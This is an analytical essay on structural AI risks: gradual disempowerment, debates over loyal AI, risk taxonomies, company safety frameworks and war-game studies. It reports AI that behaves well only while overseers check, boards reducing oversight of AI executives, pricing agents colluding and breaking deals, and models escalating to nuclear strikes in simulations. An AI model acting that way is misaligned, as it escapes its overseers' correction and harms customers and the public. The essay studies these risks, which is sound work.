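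This part of the argument is plausible but incomplete. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still has them. Pensioners cannot easily strike either, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who would not tolerate an end to elections, and that AI could replace those people too. No democracy has been in that position, so there is no historical evidence to settle the question.

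Culture is the third system. Ideas used to need people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas themselves. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' systems behave similarly. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

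### How protecting prosperity speeds the process

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an unhealthy system can corrupt a healthy one just as easily as the healthy one can correct it, so we can't count on the state to regulate the market or on public opinion to restrain the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers will have more money than before and the same reasons to spend it on lobbying and advertising.

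A government that cares only about its citizens' prosperity will still encourage automation if its neighbours are automating, because holding back would leave its exports and army behind theirs. Minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions apply to human labour but not to AI, and the government also has a reason to preserve AI's advantage, because removing it would slow growth. Students see which jobs are disappearing and stop training for them, which makes the next round of automation more necessary.

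When wages fall, the government taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income. This is humane, and refusing would be worse. But people who used to fund the state now depend on its payments, so the remedy for their lost economic power weakens their political power. If the government then tries to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they read. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another that is itself under strain. Each decision is defensible, and most citizens would probably vote for it.

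The three conditions are met more fully here than in the production web. The government is sincere, and each AI system can do exactly what its user asked. Its own citizens eventually suffer the harm, along with foreigners whose governments felt obliged to keep up.

How convincing the argument is depends on the version. Larsen complains in *Thomas Larsen’s Shortform* that "gradual disempowerment" conflates several threat models, only some of which make sense. The next objection is far more damaging to the version in which AI systems end up with the resources than to the one in which a few rich people do.

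### Would loyal agents not see it coming?

Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, made the objection in the comments below Critch's post. He asked why any company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI were loyal to the shareholders. He argued that such a company would also automate, trade with other companies and produce as efficiently as its competitors, then pass the proceeds to its shareholders, who want food and clean air. If oxygen were running short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as to build the next factory.

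A loyal AI would also warn the board about where things were heading, if only to get the directors' help in avoiding an outcome that would be terrible for the company too. Christiano concluded that every machine in the story is misaligned, and that the story is risky exactly to the extent that they are.

One possible answer is that companies which spend anything on people will lose to companies that reinvest everything. Christiano replied that they would lose very slowly. If everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, he estimated, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is even smaller. If *s* is your saving rate, your share is multiplied by

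*10,000^(s/0.99 − 1)*

| Saving rate | Growth in your wealth | Share of world wealth you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 75% | 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

The first row supports Christiano. Keeping people alive and comfortable would take a tiny part of the economy, so humane companies could afford it and still keep most of their position. The last row looks more like relative disempowerment, since people who spend half their income become 105 times richer but almost irrelevant. To spend that much, though, they would have to be buying far more than they need to survive, and taxes normally transfer a good deal from high savers to low savers.

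Another commenter applied the objection to governments. At the time of the exchange, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. The commenter argued that a handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and that they are few enough to negotiate one. They already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. If their AI advisers honestly told them that a policy would kill them and everyone else, they would have a strong reason to make a deal.

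Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* later made a version of this argument that doesn't need cooperation. Shareholders, directors and ministers like having power, so they would ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would take it away, and vote against the change if it would.

### How good the replies are

In his main reply, Critch suggested that pressure for speed would lead boards to supervise their AI chief executives less. At first, the AI meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the directors want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less well, but the directors tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but none can arrange this, partly because of competition law.

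Christiano answered that an AI which serves you only while you are checking is a central example of misalignment. He is right about the definition. A better AI would keep serving the directors' interests between meetings, so by the test used throughout these cases, much of the harm comes from a fault in the software. But he also granted that people will often be fairly happy with such systems, because the systems appear to do a good job and pass the audits. Critch treats loyalty as a matter of degree and warns against treating almost complete loyalty as complete. A system that keeps 99.99% of what matters at each of a million steps ends up with practically nothing. His arithmetic assumes that no step corrects the errors of an earlier one, but a loyal AI should correct them.

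Commitment is a harder problem. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined two groups with loyal AI. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same, provided that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, A survives, but its people are no longer in charge. A critic asked why both groups could not survive. In most markets they would, since the second-best supermarket rarely goes out of business that quickly. The example fits war, or a race with one winner, much better than ordinary trade.

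Even in those cases, loyal advisers on both sides could spot a deal that leaves everyone better off, but they can't easily assure each side that the other will keep it. Two governments might have their AI systems jointly design a third one to enforce a treaty, though each would first have to make sure that the other's system had not secretly made the new one loyal to its own government.

The AI companies' own behaviour in 2026 is a partial test of these arguments. Christiano's side can point out that the heads of the biggest developers saw a danger coming and called for a slower pace. But Anthropic's self-imposed wait was far shorter than the one its chief executive wants the law to impose on everyone, so it was evidently easier to see the problem than to negotiate a solution. The test is imperfect because human executives made these decisions, and better advisers might do better.

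The reply from unequal ownership seems to me the strongest, and it accepts almost everything Christiano said. Loyal AI protects the people it is loyal to, in proportion to what they own or control. Suppose the owners of automated companies want more land for data centres, and their AI systems buy it at a fair price from willing sellers. Rents and food prices rise, but the owners can pay. A family that used to live on wages may own no shares, and its government may have no AI profits to tax. Even if the family also has a perfectly loyal AI adviser, that adviser has nothing to offer in a negotiation. The critics predicted that *some* people would keep most of the power, which could be true even if nearly everyone else lost it.

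Other harms fall outside every agent's instructions. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, so an AI told to raise the share price could harm the shareholders it obeys. An investor who holds shares in two rivals gains nothing when one ruins the other. Shareholders exist and could correct these losses by changing the instructions, but the people who inherit Bob's world cannot, because nobody buys a strategy AI on their behalf.

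The objection therefore mainly weakens the ending of the production web scenario. An economy of truly loyal systems would probably not use up its owners' oxygen. It could still leave a large part of humanity with no say and an income that depends on other people's goodwill, and fixing the software would not help with that.

### Several crises at once

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, avoids the dispute about loyalty by assuming that no AI agent has unlimited appetites. The paper also assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that change is slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools. Even so, it argues, AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The model makes three claims:

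- AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment.
- Together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total is large enough to cause a catastrophe or to be one.

Suppose mass layoffs alone would do 10 units of harm, because the government would respond with new benefits, and disinformation alone would also do 10. If disinformation prevents voters from agreeing on what caused the layoffs, the government never provides the benefits and the layoffs do 40 units of harm, which brings the total to 50 instead of 20.

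The model depends on the second claim, but interactions can also reduce harm. For example, widespread layoffs might lead a majority to support slowing AI down before it caused worse harm. Bales deliberately leaves out such benefits and compares the exercise to NASA studying how a mission might fail. The paper therefore gives a reason to investigate the danger but no estimate of its size.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published in July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion more informally. Its author guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the result will most likely be a "hot mess", with many contributing factors and no single cause. The essay argues that a permanent underclass is unlikely as long as democracy survives, because a government whose voters are in widespread economic pain will have to act, and distrust of AI already unites voters of both American parties.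 The author worries more about whether democracy will survive, because legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. The essay proposes giving strong AI to oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens, which would also partly address the problem of speed.

### What could test these claims

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They would also measure the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. A lasting fall in labour's 60% share of GDP would be an obvious warning. But none of these figures would show whether the AI systems were loyal or who was collecting the profits.

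Simulated markets are more relevant to the disagreement between Critch and Christiano, because they show what AI agents do when they can bargain. In the business simulations described earlier, some models formed cartels, so capable agents can find deals that benefit the businesses they run. The models did not always keep these deals, which is a very small example of the commitment problem. The customers, who had no agents to bargain for them, would have paid for the deals. A more useful experiment would give every simulated person an agent but divide property very unequally, then record what the poorest people still had after several years of trading.

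## Do the usual risk categories miss these cases?

In all six cases, somebody can plausibly claim to mean well. Beyond that, they have less in common than one might expect.

| Case | Who acts | For whom | Who suffers | Did the AI do as intended? | What drives the harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence campaigns | US military | Americans | Filipinos and others abroad | Hardly any AI involved | Outsiders' health left out of the decision | Strong on the events, none on the number harmed |
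| Cyber operations | Contractors with government approval | American victims of crime | Owners of hijacked machines, and possibly everyone in a crisis | Yes, in the hypothetical operation | One side's defence looks like an attack | Real programme, invented incident |
| Pricing and selling | Firms | Shareholders | Customers | Yes for prices, partly for sales pitches | Tacit collusion, and training for approval | Repeated experiments and some field data |
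| Developers' race | AI companies | Investors, and humanity as the founders see it | Everyone | No, the disaster comes from AI that fails | Each company trades safety for speed | Documented rivalry, theoretical disaster |
| Sabotage | Governments | Their citizens | The rival's citizens, or everyone in a war | The attack comes before the AI is finished | Fear of a rival's lead | Theory and a few weak precedents |
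| Economy of loyal AI | Firms, owners and governments | Owners and voters | People with little property, and later generations | Yes, in the most convincing version | Institutions stop needing people's work | Argument only |

The cases differ most on whether the AI does what its owner wants. Only in the pricing experiments and the economy of loyal AI does it do so with little dispute. The cases also differ in how many actors would have to change course. If the officers in Tampa had not invented Filipino personas, there would have been no posts to read, and the US government could end the cyber programme by itself. But if Anthropic closed, the race would continue. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, only some of the six cases are structural.

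The evidence is strongest for the smallest harms, because researchers can run a simulated market 21 times and measure the overcharge but can't do the same with the world economy. People who require strong evidence before they worry will therefore worry mainly about prices.

### How four published schemes sort the cases

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, so that risks in the same group can be addressed with similar remedies. Their plan covers two of their four areas, misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, already handles most of them. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own approach, often including new norms or institutions that a single developer cannot create.

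*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it and whether it was intentional. It uses "intentional" in an unusual sense, to mean that the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing some goal. A landlord who raises rents and expects some tenants to lose their homes would count, even if he wishes them well. The team coded 34% of the risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 31% as unclear. They followed each original author's presentation, so two accounts of the same event could get different codes.

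The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misuse as deliberately using AI to cause harm, although its section headings use the narrower term "malicious use". Its chapter on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sorts risks by the kind of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the Code's four headings: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code calls all four "systemic", but in EU law the word refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the cause.

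The placements below are inferences from the published definitions.

| Case | DeepMind | MIT repository | International report | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence campaigns | Misuse, if the developer objects | Human, intentional | Misuse | Harmful manipulation |
| Cyber operations | Mistake, then structural | Human or AI, unintentional | Misuse, read literally | Cyber offence |
| Pricing | Structural only in a loose sense, or misalignment if the developer objects | AI, intentional if it expects high prices | Systemic in spirit, but not discussed | None |
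| Developers' race | Structural, leading to misalignment | Human, unintentional | An obstacle to managing risk | Loss of control, at the end |
| Sabotage | Structural | Human, intentional for the attack and unintentional for a war | None | Cyber offence, if digital |
| Economy of loyal AI | Structural | Human or unclear, unintentional | Systemic | Loss of control, read broadly |

The hypothetical cyber operation involves two kinds of risk that the DeepMind plan leaves out, mistakes and structural risks. The agent made a mistake when it shut down the foreign security service's machines, because it did not know whose they were. The retaliation would be a structural risk because it would come from the two governments' fear of each other.

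The pricing case is hard to classify because DeepMind's definitions refer to what the developer wants, and the merchant is only a user. GPT-4 wrote about avoiding price wars in its own notes. If OpenAI does not want its models to keep prices high, this behavior could count as misalignment even though the merchant is pleased with the results.

The EU Code covers the first two cases well because its risk categories don't depend on the user's motive. A model that can manipulate a population is on its list whether the user is a gang or a ministry. But the Code has no category for overcharging, and a missile strike on a data centre is outside its scope.

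### What counts as misuse

So do the usual categories miss these cases? That depends mostly on the definition of misuse, and at least four are in use.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described misuse as *unethical use*, with malice as the clearest example. By that definition, the rat-poison post was misuse, whatever its author felt about Filipinos. The cyber programme might be misuse too, but people who disagree about its ethics would also disagree about whether it was misuse.

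A narrower definition covers only outcomes that people wanted. It would include the distrust of Sinovac, since creating that distrust was the whole purpose, but not the deaths, since nobody seems to have wanted Filipinos to die of COVID.

DeepMind's definition of misuse requires an *adversarial user*, someone who acts against the developer's wishes. If a company sells the Pentagon a system for influence operations and the Pentagon uses it as the contract specifies, the Pentagon is not an adversarial user. This is therefore not misuse under the definition, even if the system spreads the same false stories that the soldiers in Tampa spread.

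By contrast, Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* has the broadest definition of misuse. It includes every existential catastrophe that results from human decisions, as long as the AI is not clearly working against its operators. Wars, stable dictatorships and the slow decay of institutions all qualify. Under this definition, catastrophic versions of the sabotage and loyal-economy cases are misuse, but the race is not, because it ends with AI that nobody controls.

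A wide enough definition of "misuse" covers nearly all of these cases. But the label is then little help in deciding what to do, because it applies both to a terrorist with a pathogen and to an economy whose voters made defensible choices for thirty years. DeepMind's definition is meant for selecting remedies, and it suits that purpose better. It leaves most of these cases in the structural area, where they are named and illustrated with a few examples, but there is no plan for addressing them.

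### A gap in the categories or in the attention

Andrew Critch has argued for years that the standard pair of categories leaves a gap. *TASRA* (2023), the taxonomy he wrote with Stuart Russell, instead sorts harms by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Harms for which no unified group is mainly accountable fall under "diffusion of responsibility", which fits the production web well. "State weaponization" covers AI that states use in war, civil war or law enforcement, whether or not the state means well. Critch and Russell designed the scheme to be exhaustive, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee it is useful, since an arbitrary criterion could also cover every risk.

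Kyle Kilian makes a related case in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*. He argues that as AI spreads through political and economic life, it can create system-wide dangers that neither a faulty product nor a malicious user explains.

Researchers have doubted that the familiar scenarios cover everything. Martin draws on a 2019 survey that asked them to divide probability among five kinds of AI catastrophe and "other". The median respondent gave "other" 20%, but median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 out of 7. The result is therefore better evidence that researchers were uneasy about the list than that it misses any particular danger.

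*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) keeps the categories of misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and treats race dynamics, corporate indifference and coordination failures as "amplifiers" that make all three worse, rather than as a fourth category. This fits the developers' race, where competition makes a misaligned system more likely, but not the pricing experiments, where the harm was the sellers' mutual restraint itself and there was no separate danger for competition to amplify.

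Even if every case fits a risk category, people may neglect that category. In the MIT repository, "competitive dynamics" accounts for 1% of the risks and appears in 21% of the documents, while cyberattacks and weapons account for 5% of the risks and appear in 57% of the documents. These are rough measures of attention, since one entry may summarise a sentence and another a chapter.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think competition deserves more attention. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise them. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the top risk, AI with dangerous capabilities. The experts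 gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%), compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

The experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations. Competitive dynamics was not among the five, though it stayed above 5%, like everything else on the list. Power centralisation was one of them, as was inequality and unemployment (counted as one risk). These two are closer to the economy of loyal AI, which suggests that the experts thought the slower danger was harder to fix.

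The percentages need careful reading because the threshold for catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The financial threshold is only about ten times the estimated damage from NotPetya, so a 16.6% chance of "catastrophe" is a much weaker claim than a 16.6% chance of mass death. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of belief and don't claim that they match real frequencies. The study also defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes the release of "unsafe and error-prone systems" more likely. That definition fits the developers' race almost exactly, but has little to do with software that works and overcharges people.

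The experts also judged that users and the general public were the most exposed to AI risks, while developers, governments and other governing bodies were the most responsible for reducing them, which suggests the same externality exists across the whole field.

### Dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo would drop the categories of misuse and misalignment altogether. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk he offered as a provocation, Ngo (2024) argued that misusing an AI agent will increasingly mean telling it to carry out a task on its own. Once instructed, the agent looks much like one that decided to do the same thing unprompted. The technical work also overlaps, because detecting a model that waits for the right moment to betray its developer is a lot like detecting one that someone has given a hidden trigger.

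Ngo argued that the identity of the actor matters more for policy than the risk category. Biological weapons held by terrorists or by states are both "misuse" threats, but the recommended policies are opposite. If the worry is terrorists, keeping powerful models closed looks sensible. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons and will have powerful AI anyway. If states are the worry, openly available models might be worth having because they help everyone else prepare a defence.

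Ngo's replacement is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking company. Ngo argued that people usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge of such a group.

His point about actors is right, which is why the comparison above begins with who acts. But the replacement label handles these six cases worse than the old terms do. Two shopkeepers whose software keeps prices high are not grabbing power. A contractor with written approval from two American officials is acting legitimately in Washington's view but not in Moscow's. In the developers' race, people would apply the label to whichever company they distrusted. "Illegitimate" works as a test only where people already agree about who has which rights, and several of these cases exist because people disagree about that.

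### Accidents that somebody saw coming

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the pair for a different reason. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he complained that calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and absolves the people responsible. He wrote that some of them will almost certainly have known better, and that having "good intentions" is no excuse.

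Several readers thought he had misunderstood the word. John Wentworth said that to him an industrial accident suggests a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Steven Byrnes pointed to the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, said that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Shah thought "structural" was more likely to excuse everyone, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

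Byrnes also defended the distinction itself, saying he needed it to correct newcomers, who tend to assume that if AI killed everyone, somebody must have wanted it to. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident, and asked another commenter whether "intended" meant that people sought an outcome or only that they could have predicted it.

The critics are more convincing about the word, but Krueger's question exposes a real weakness in the pair of categories. State Department officials warned that the Sinovac campaign would stir up fear in a health crisis, and commanders went ahead. They did not seek deaths, but the harm was not just bad luck either. Courts routinely handle conduct that falls between the two, under names such as negligence and recklessness. The MIT coding partly captures such conduct because it records whether the harm was expected.

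Rob Bensinger raised a practical difficulty with putting negligence in the name. An engineer who hears about "recklessness risk" will notice that he doesn't feel reckless and conclude that the warning is for somebody else. Well-meaning people are especially likely to do this, because they have more reason than most to think well of themselves.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues from three historical technological disasters that AI organisations may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice". On this account, a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift, because the pressures that cause the drift also affect those processes. An analogy with three disasters cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that looking only for malice or negligence would miss some sources of harm.

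### When "structural" explains too little

Structural risk is the natural category for most of these cases, but writers define it differently. DeepMind uses it for harms that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. Chin notes that writers often use it for complex chains of causes, with feedback loops and cascading failures. The International AI Safety Report's nearest term, "systemic", refers to the effects of widespread deployment. The pricing experiments with two sellers don't meet DeepMind's definition, because changing one seller's instructions lowers prices, but they would meet a looser one.

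A minister who learns that a danger is structural still does not know whom to contact about it. Stopping two governments from sabotaging each other's data centres requires a way to verify what the computers are doing, while preserving people's leverage in an automated economy may require wider ownership of the machines. These problems have almost nothing in common beyond the label. DeepMind set structural risks aside on the grounds that each needs its own approach, which comes close to admitting that they are not a single category.

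Martin's category of decay has the same vagueness. He rated it highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because without an identifiable way for things to fail, there is no obvious path to an existential catastrophe. The lack of an obvious path could mean that the danger is small or, equally, that nobody has worked out the steps.

The term is still useful for its original purpose, which was to remind people to look beyond the immediate cause of a harm. Shah and colleagues also note that better alignment techniques would help with structural risks, since a government can regulate how models behave only if developers can control that behavior.

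Chin proposes describing a risk along seven dimensions instead of putting it in one category. These include whether anyone intended the harm, whether it came from the AI's competence or its failure, how many agents were involved, and whether it spilled over onto third parties. Keeping prices high would be unintentional on the merchants' part, competent, multi-agent and external. Chin also matches remedies to types of risk. For spillovers, he suggests impact assessments and mechanism design, which means changing the rules so that the harmful choice no longer benefits whoever makes it. He avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some risks don't have one.

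### Aligned with whom?

Most of the schemes treat alignment as part of the solution, but in these cases whether it helps depends on whose wishes the AI follows. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI system is *directly* aligned if it pursues the goals of whoever operates it, and *socially* aligned if it also takes account of everyone its actions affect. Better engineering can solve the direct problem, but solving the social problem also takes laws and norms, because it usually arises when an individual's goals conflict with the group's.

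The simulated market used earlier shows how far apart the two can be. In that market, the benefit to customers (what they would have been willing to pay, minus what they paid) when both sellers charge *p* is

*25 × ln(2e^((2 − p)/0.25) + 1)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. When both prices rise from the competitive 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92, this falls from about 72 to 33, a loss of 39. The two sellers together gain about 23. A directly aligned pricing system therefore does well by its owner while leaving sellers and customers as a group 16 worse off.

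Two pricing systems that valued customers' money as much as their owners' would both charge 1, the cost of making a unit. Their owners would earn nothing, so no shopkeeper would buy one. It follows, as Korinek and Balwit conclude, that firms will not choose social alignment for themselves and that somebody has to require it of all of them at once. A competition authority would probably accept a price of 1.47 rather than insist on 1.

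The idea is harder to apply between countries. A socially aligned cyber agent would have to weigh the interests of the clinics in Ohio against those of the innocent businesses on hijacked servers, and perhaps those of the foreign security service too. No government has agreed to let software decide how much each party's interests count, and there is no higher authority that can impose such a decision on governments.

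Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that direct alignment can add to the danger. A misaligned AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity may take over, while an aligned one will do what its operators want, including when they have "thoughtless or even malicious goals". Operators need control over an AI to carry out a plan with it, so each improvement in control also makes bad plans more workable. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

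Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are mainly concerned with people who seize power, but "thoughtless" describes several of these cases better than "malicious" does. An unreliable persuasion system would have been of little use to the officers who wanted to embarrass China. The trade-off between aligning AI and preventing its misuse is weaker in the developers' race, where better alignment would directly prevent the disaster. None of this means that unaligned AI is safer. They recommend making AI systems more robust, keeping control measures around them and, above all, governing them well.

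### Whether motive matters

A sceptic could object that sorting risks by intention doesn't matter, since a patient's death is just as bad whatever the minister intended. One way to test this objection is to ask whether the usual defences against misuse still work when the user means well.

*Deterrence* works by making people fear the consequences of their actions. Officers who believe they are protecting their country and have a secret order from the defence secretary have little reason to expect punishment. Honest companies may be easier to deter than criminals, because they can be found, have reputations to protect, and mostly want to obey the law once they know what it forbids. The ban on deceptive advertising doesn't require proof of intent, so it works on sincere sellers as well as cynical ones. Threats between governments can backfire. In the worked example of sabotage, two peaceful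 states with ordinary AI projects each acquired a reason to attack because each was watching for a threat from the other.

*Access limits* fail more completely. DeepMind proposes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and Chin lists "know your customer" checks among the standard measures against intentional harm, but a well-meaning ministry passes any such check. Contractors in the American cyber programme have to pass vetting before they may break into systems. Limits that apply to everyone, such as the waiting period Dario Amodei wants before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, don't depend on telling good users from bad ones.

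*Refusal*, where developers train a model to turn down harmful requests, depends on the request looking harmful. "Maximise long-run profit" does not look harmful, and neither does a request for an accurate article about a delayed hospital. Rules about specific conduct work better. Agents told to avoid collusion charged lower prices, and OpenAI's refusal to train a model on election content stopped two researchers with honest aims, just as it would have stopped a propagandist.

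The sceptic is therefore right that motive doesn't matter for rules that name an act or an outcome. But motive still matters in practice, because much of the current defence against misuse consists of safeguards that try to filter out bad people.

It also matters because good intentions make some remedies possible. If neither of the two states that were deciding whether to automate their defences cared about being ahead, inspectors could keep both from automating by making each less afraid of the other. Inspectors would achieve nothing with a government that wanted to attack.

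## How safety evaluations would have to change

Before releasing a powerful model, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do. The largest companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and the safeguards they promise. Most of these tests concern people who should never have had access to the model, or models that act against their owners. Few cover harm caused by legitimate customers, such as an army or a health ministry with a signed contract.

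### Whom the frameworks guard against

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one covers a team with millions of dollars that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. The third covers the risk that the model itself sabotages the work of people who rely on it. The fourth covers AI that automates research, and it is the only one for which Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that no user, "including those backed by top-tier states", has become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That recommendation also covers malicious insiders, up to the chief executive.

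Read literally, "no user" includes a government with a contract. But the measures Anthropic expects developers to need mostly defend against model theft and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and an authorised user may not have to steal or jailbreak the model. Anthropic also says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations unless other developers do. The policy has no threshold for persuasion because it focuses on a few catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage rules and its research on social effects.

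OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability, none of which is persuasion. When that version came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and watching for violations after release. An army's advertising to foreigners is not obviously political campaigning or lobbying, so these restrictions might not cover it.

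OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations, but gives it no capability tiers, while cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three, with examples. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release often suits these risks better than testing beforehand. The people described in the tiers for the other risks are mostly novices, small organisations and experts. The framework's definition of severe harm includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Software that overcharged millions of tenants by a few dollars a month could exceed that sum without causing any such incident.

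Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines misuse as harm done by "threat actors" with deployed or stolen models, but it also has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches this threshold when it can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) tests for this by measuring volunteers' attitudes, assigning them at random to one of three groups, and then measuring their attitudes and behaviour again. One group uses no AI, one uses a model explicitly instructed to steer people, and one uses a model without those instructions. This is the most direct company test of persuasion, but it measures only effects on the person in the conversation.

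Google may skip its full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, and it treats small private deployments as potentially much safer than public ones. That makes sense for misuse by criminals, since a model with fewer users is likely to have fewer criminals among them. But a deployment to a special operations command is also small and private, and that one customer could use the model to talk with millions of people.

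The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to assess the four risks listed earlier, whoever the user is. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep adding safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty to look for other risks gives evaluators their best chance to test for the harms discussed here. But the Code is only a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the Code's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Code is more likely to help tenants than the owners of hijacked servers.

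| | People the tests have in mind | Persuasion | Harm by an authorised user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Novices, well-funded teams, insiders, and state-backed users at the top threshold | No threshold | Within the wording of the top threshold, but no specific test |
| OpenAI | Novices, small organisations, experts | Left mainly to monitoring after release | Usage rules and monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | "Threat actors", mostly with low to medium resources | Exploratory threshold and tests on volunteers | No specific test |
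| EU Code | Anyone, since it sorts risks by type of harm | Developers must always assess it | Possible under the duty to look for other risks |

Trusted customers may get weaker safeguards. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed to vet partners who needed its safeguards adjusted by judging how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was. The 2026 policy still allows exemptions from some automatic filters for trusted users. This practice is reasonable, because a biologist working on vaccines needs such an exemption. But a well-meaning ministry's good intentions would be accepted in place of a test of what its project might do to other people.

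### War games with models as leaders

Researchers outside the companies have come closer to testing harm by states. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries in a simulated conflict. All five models they tried, which are now long out of date, showed some tendency to escalate, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and notified only that model.

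The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices, while Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the rival, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which they did about 7% of the time.

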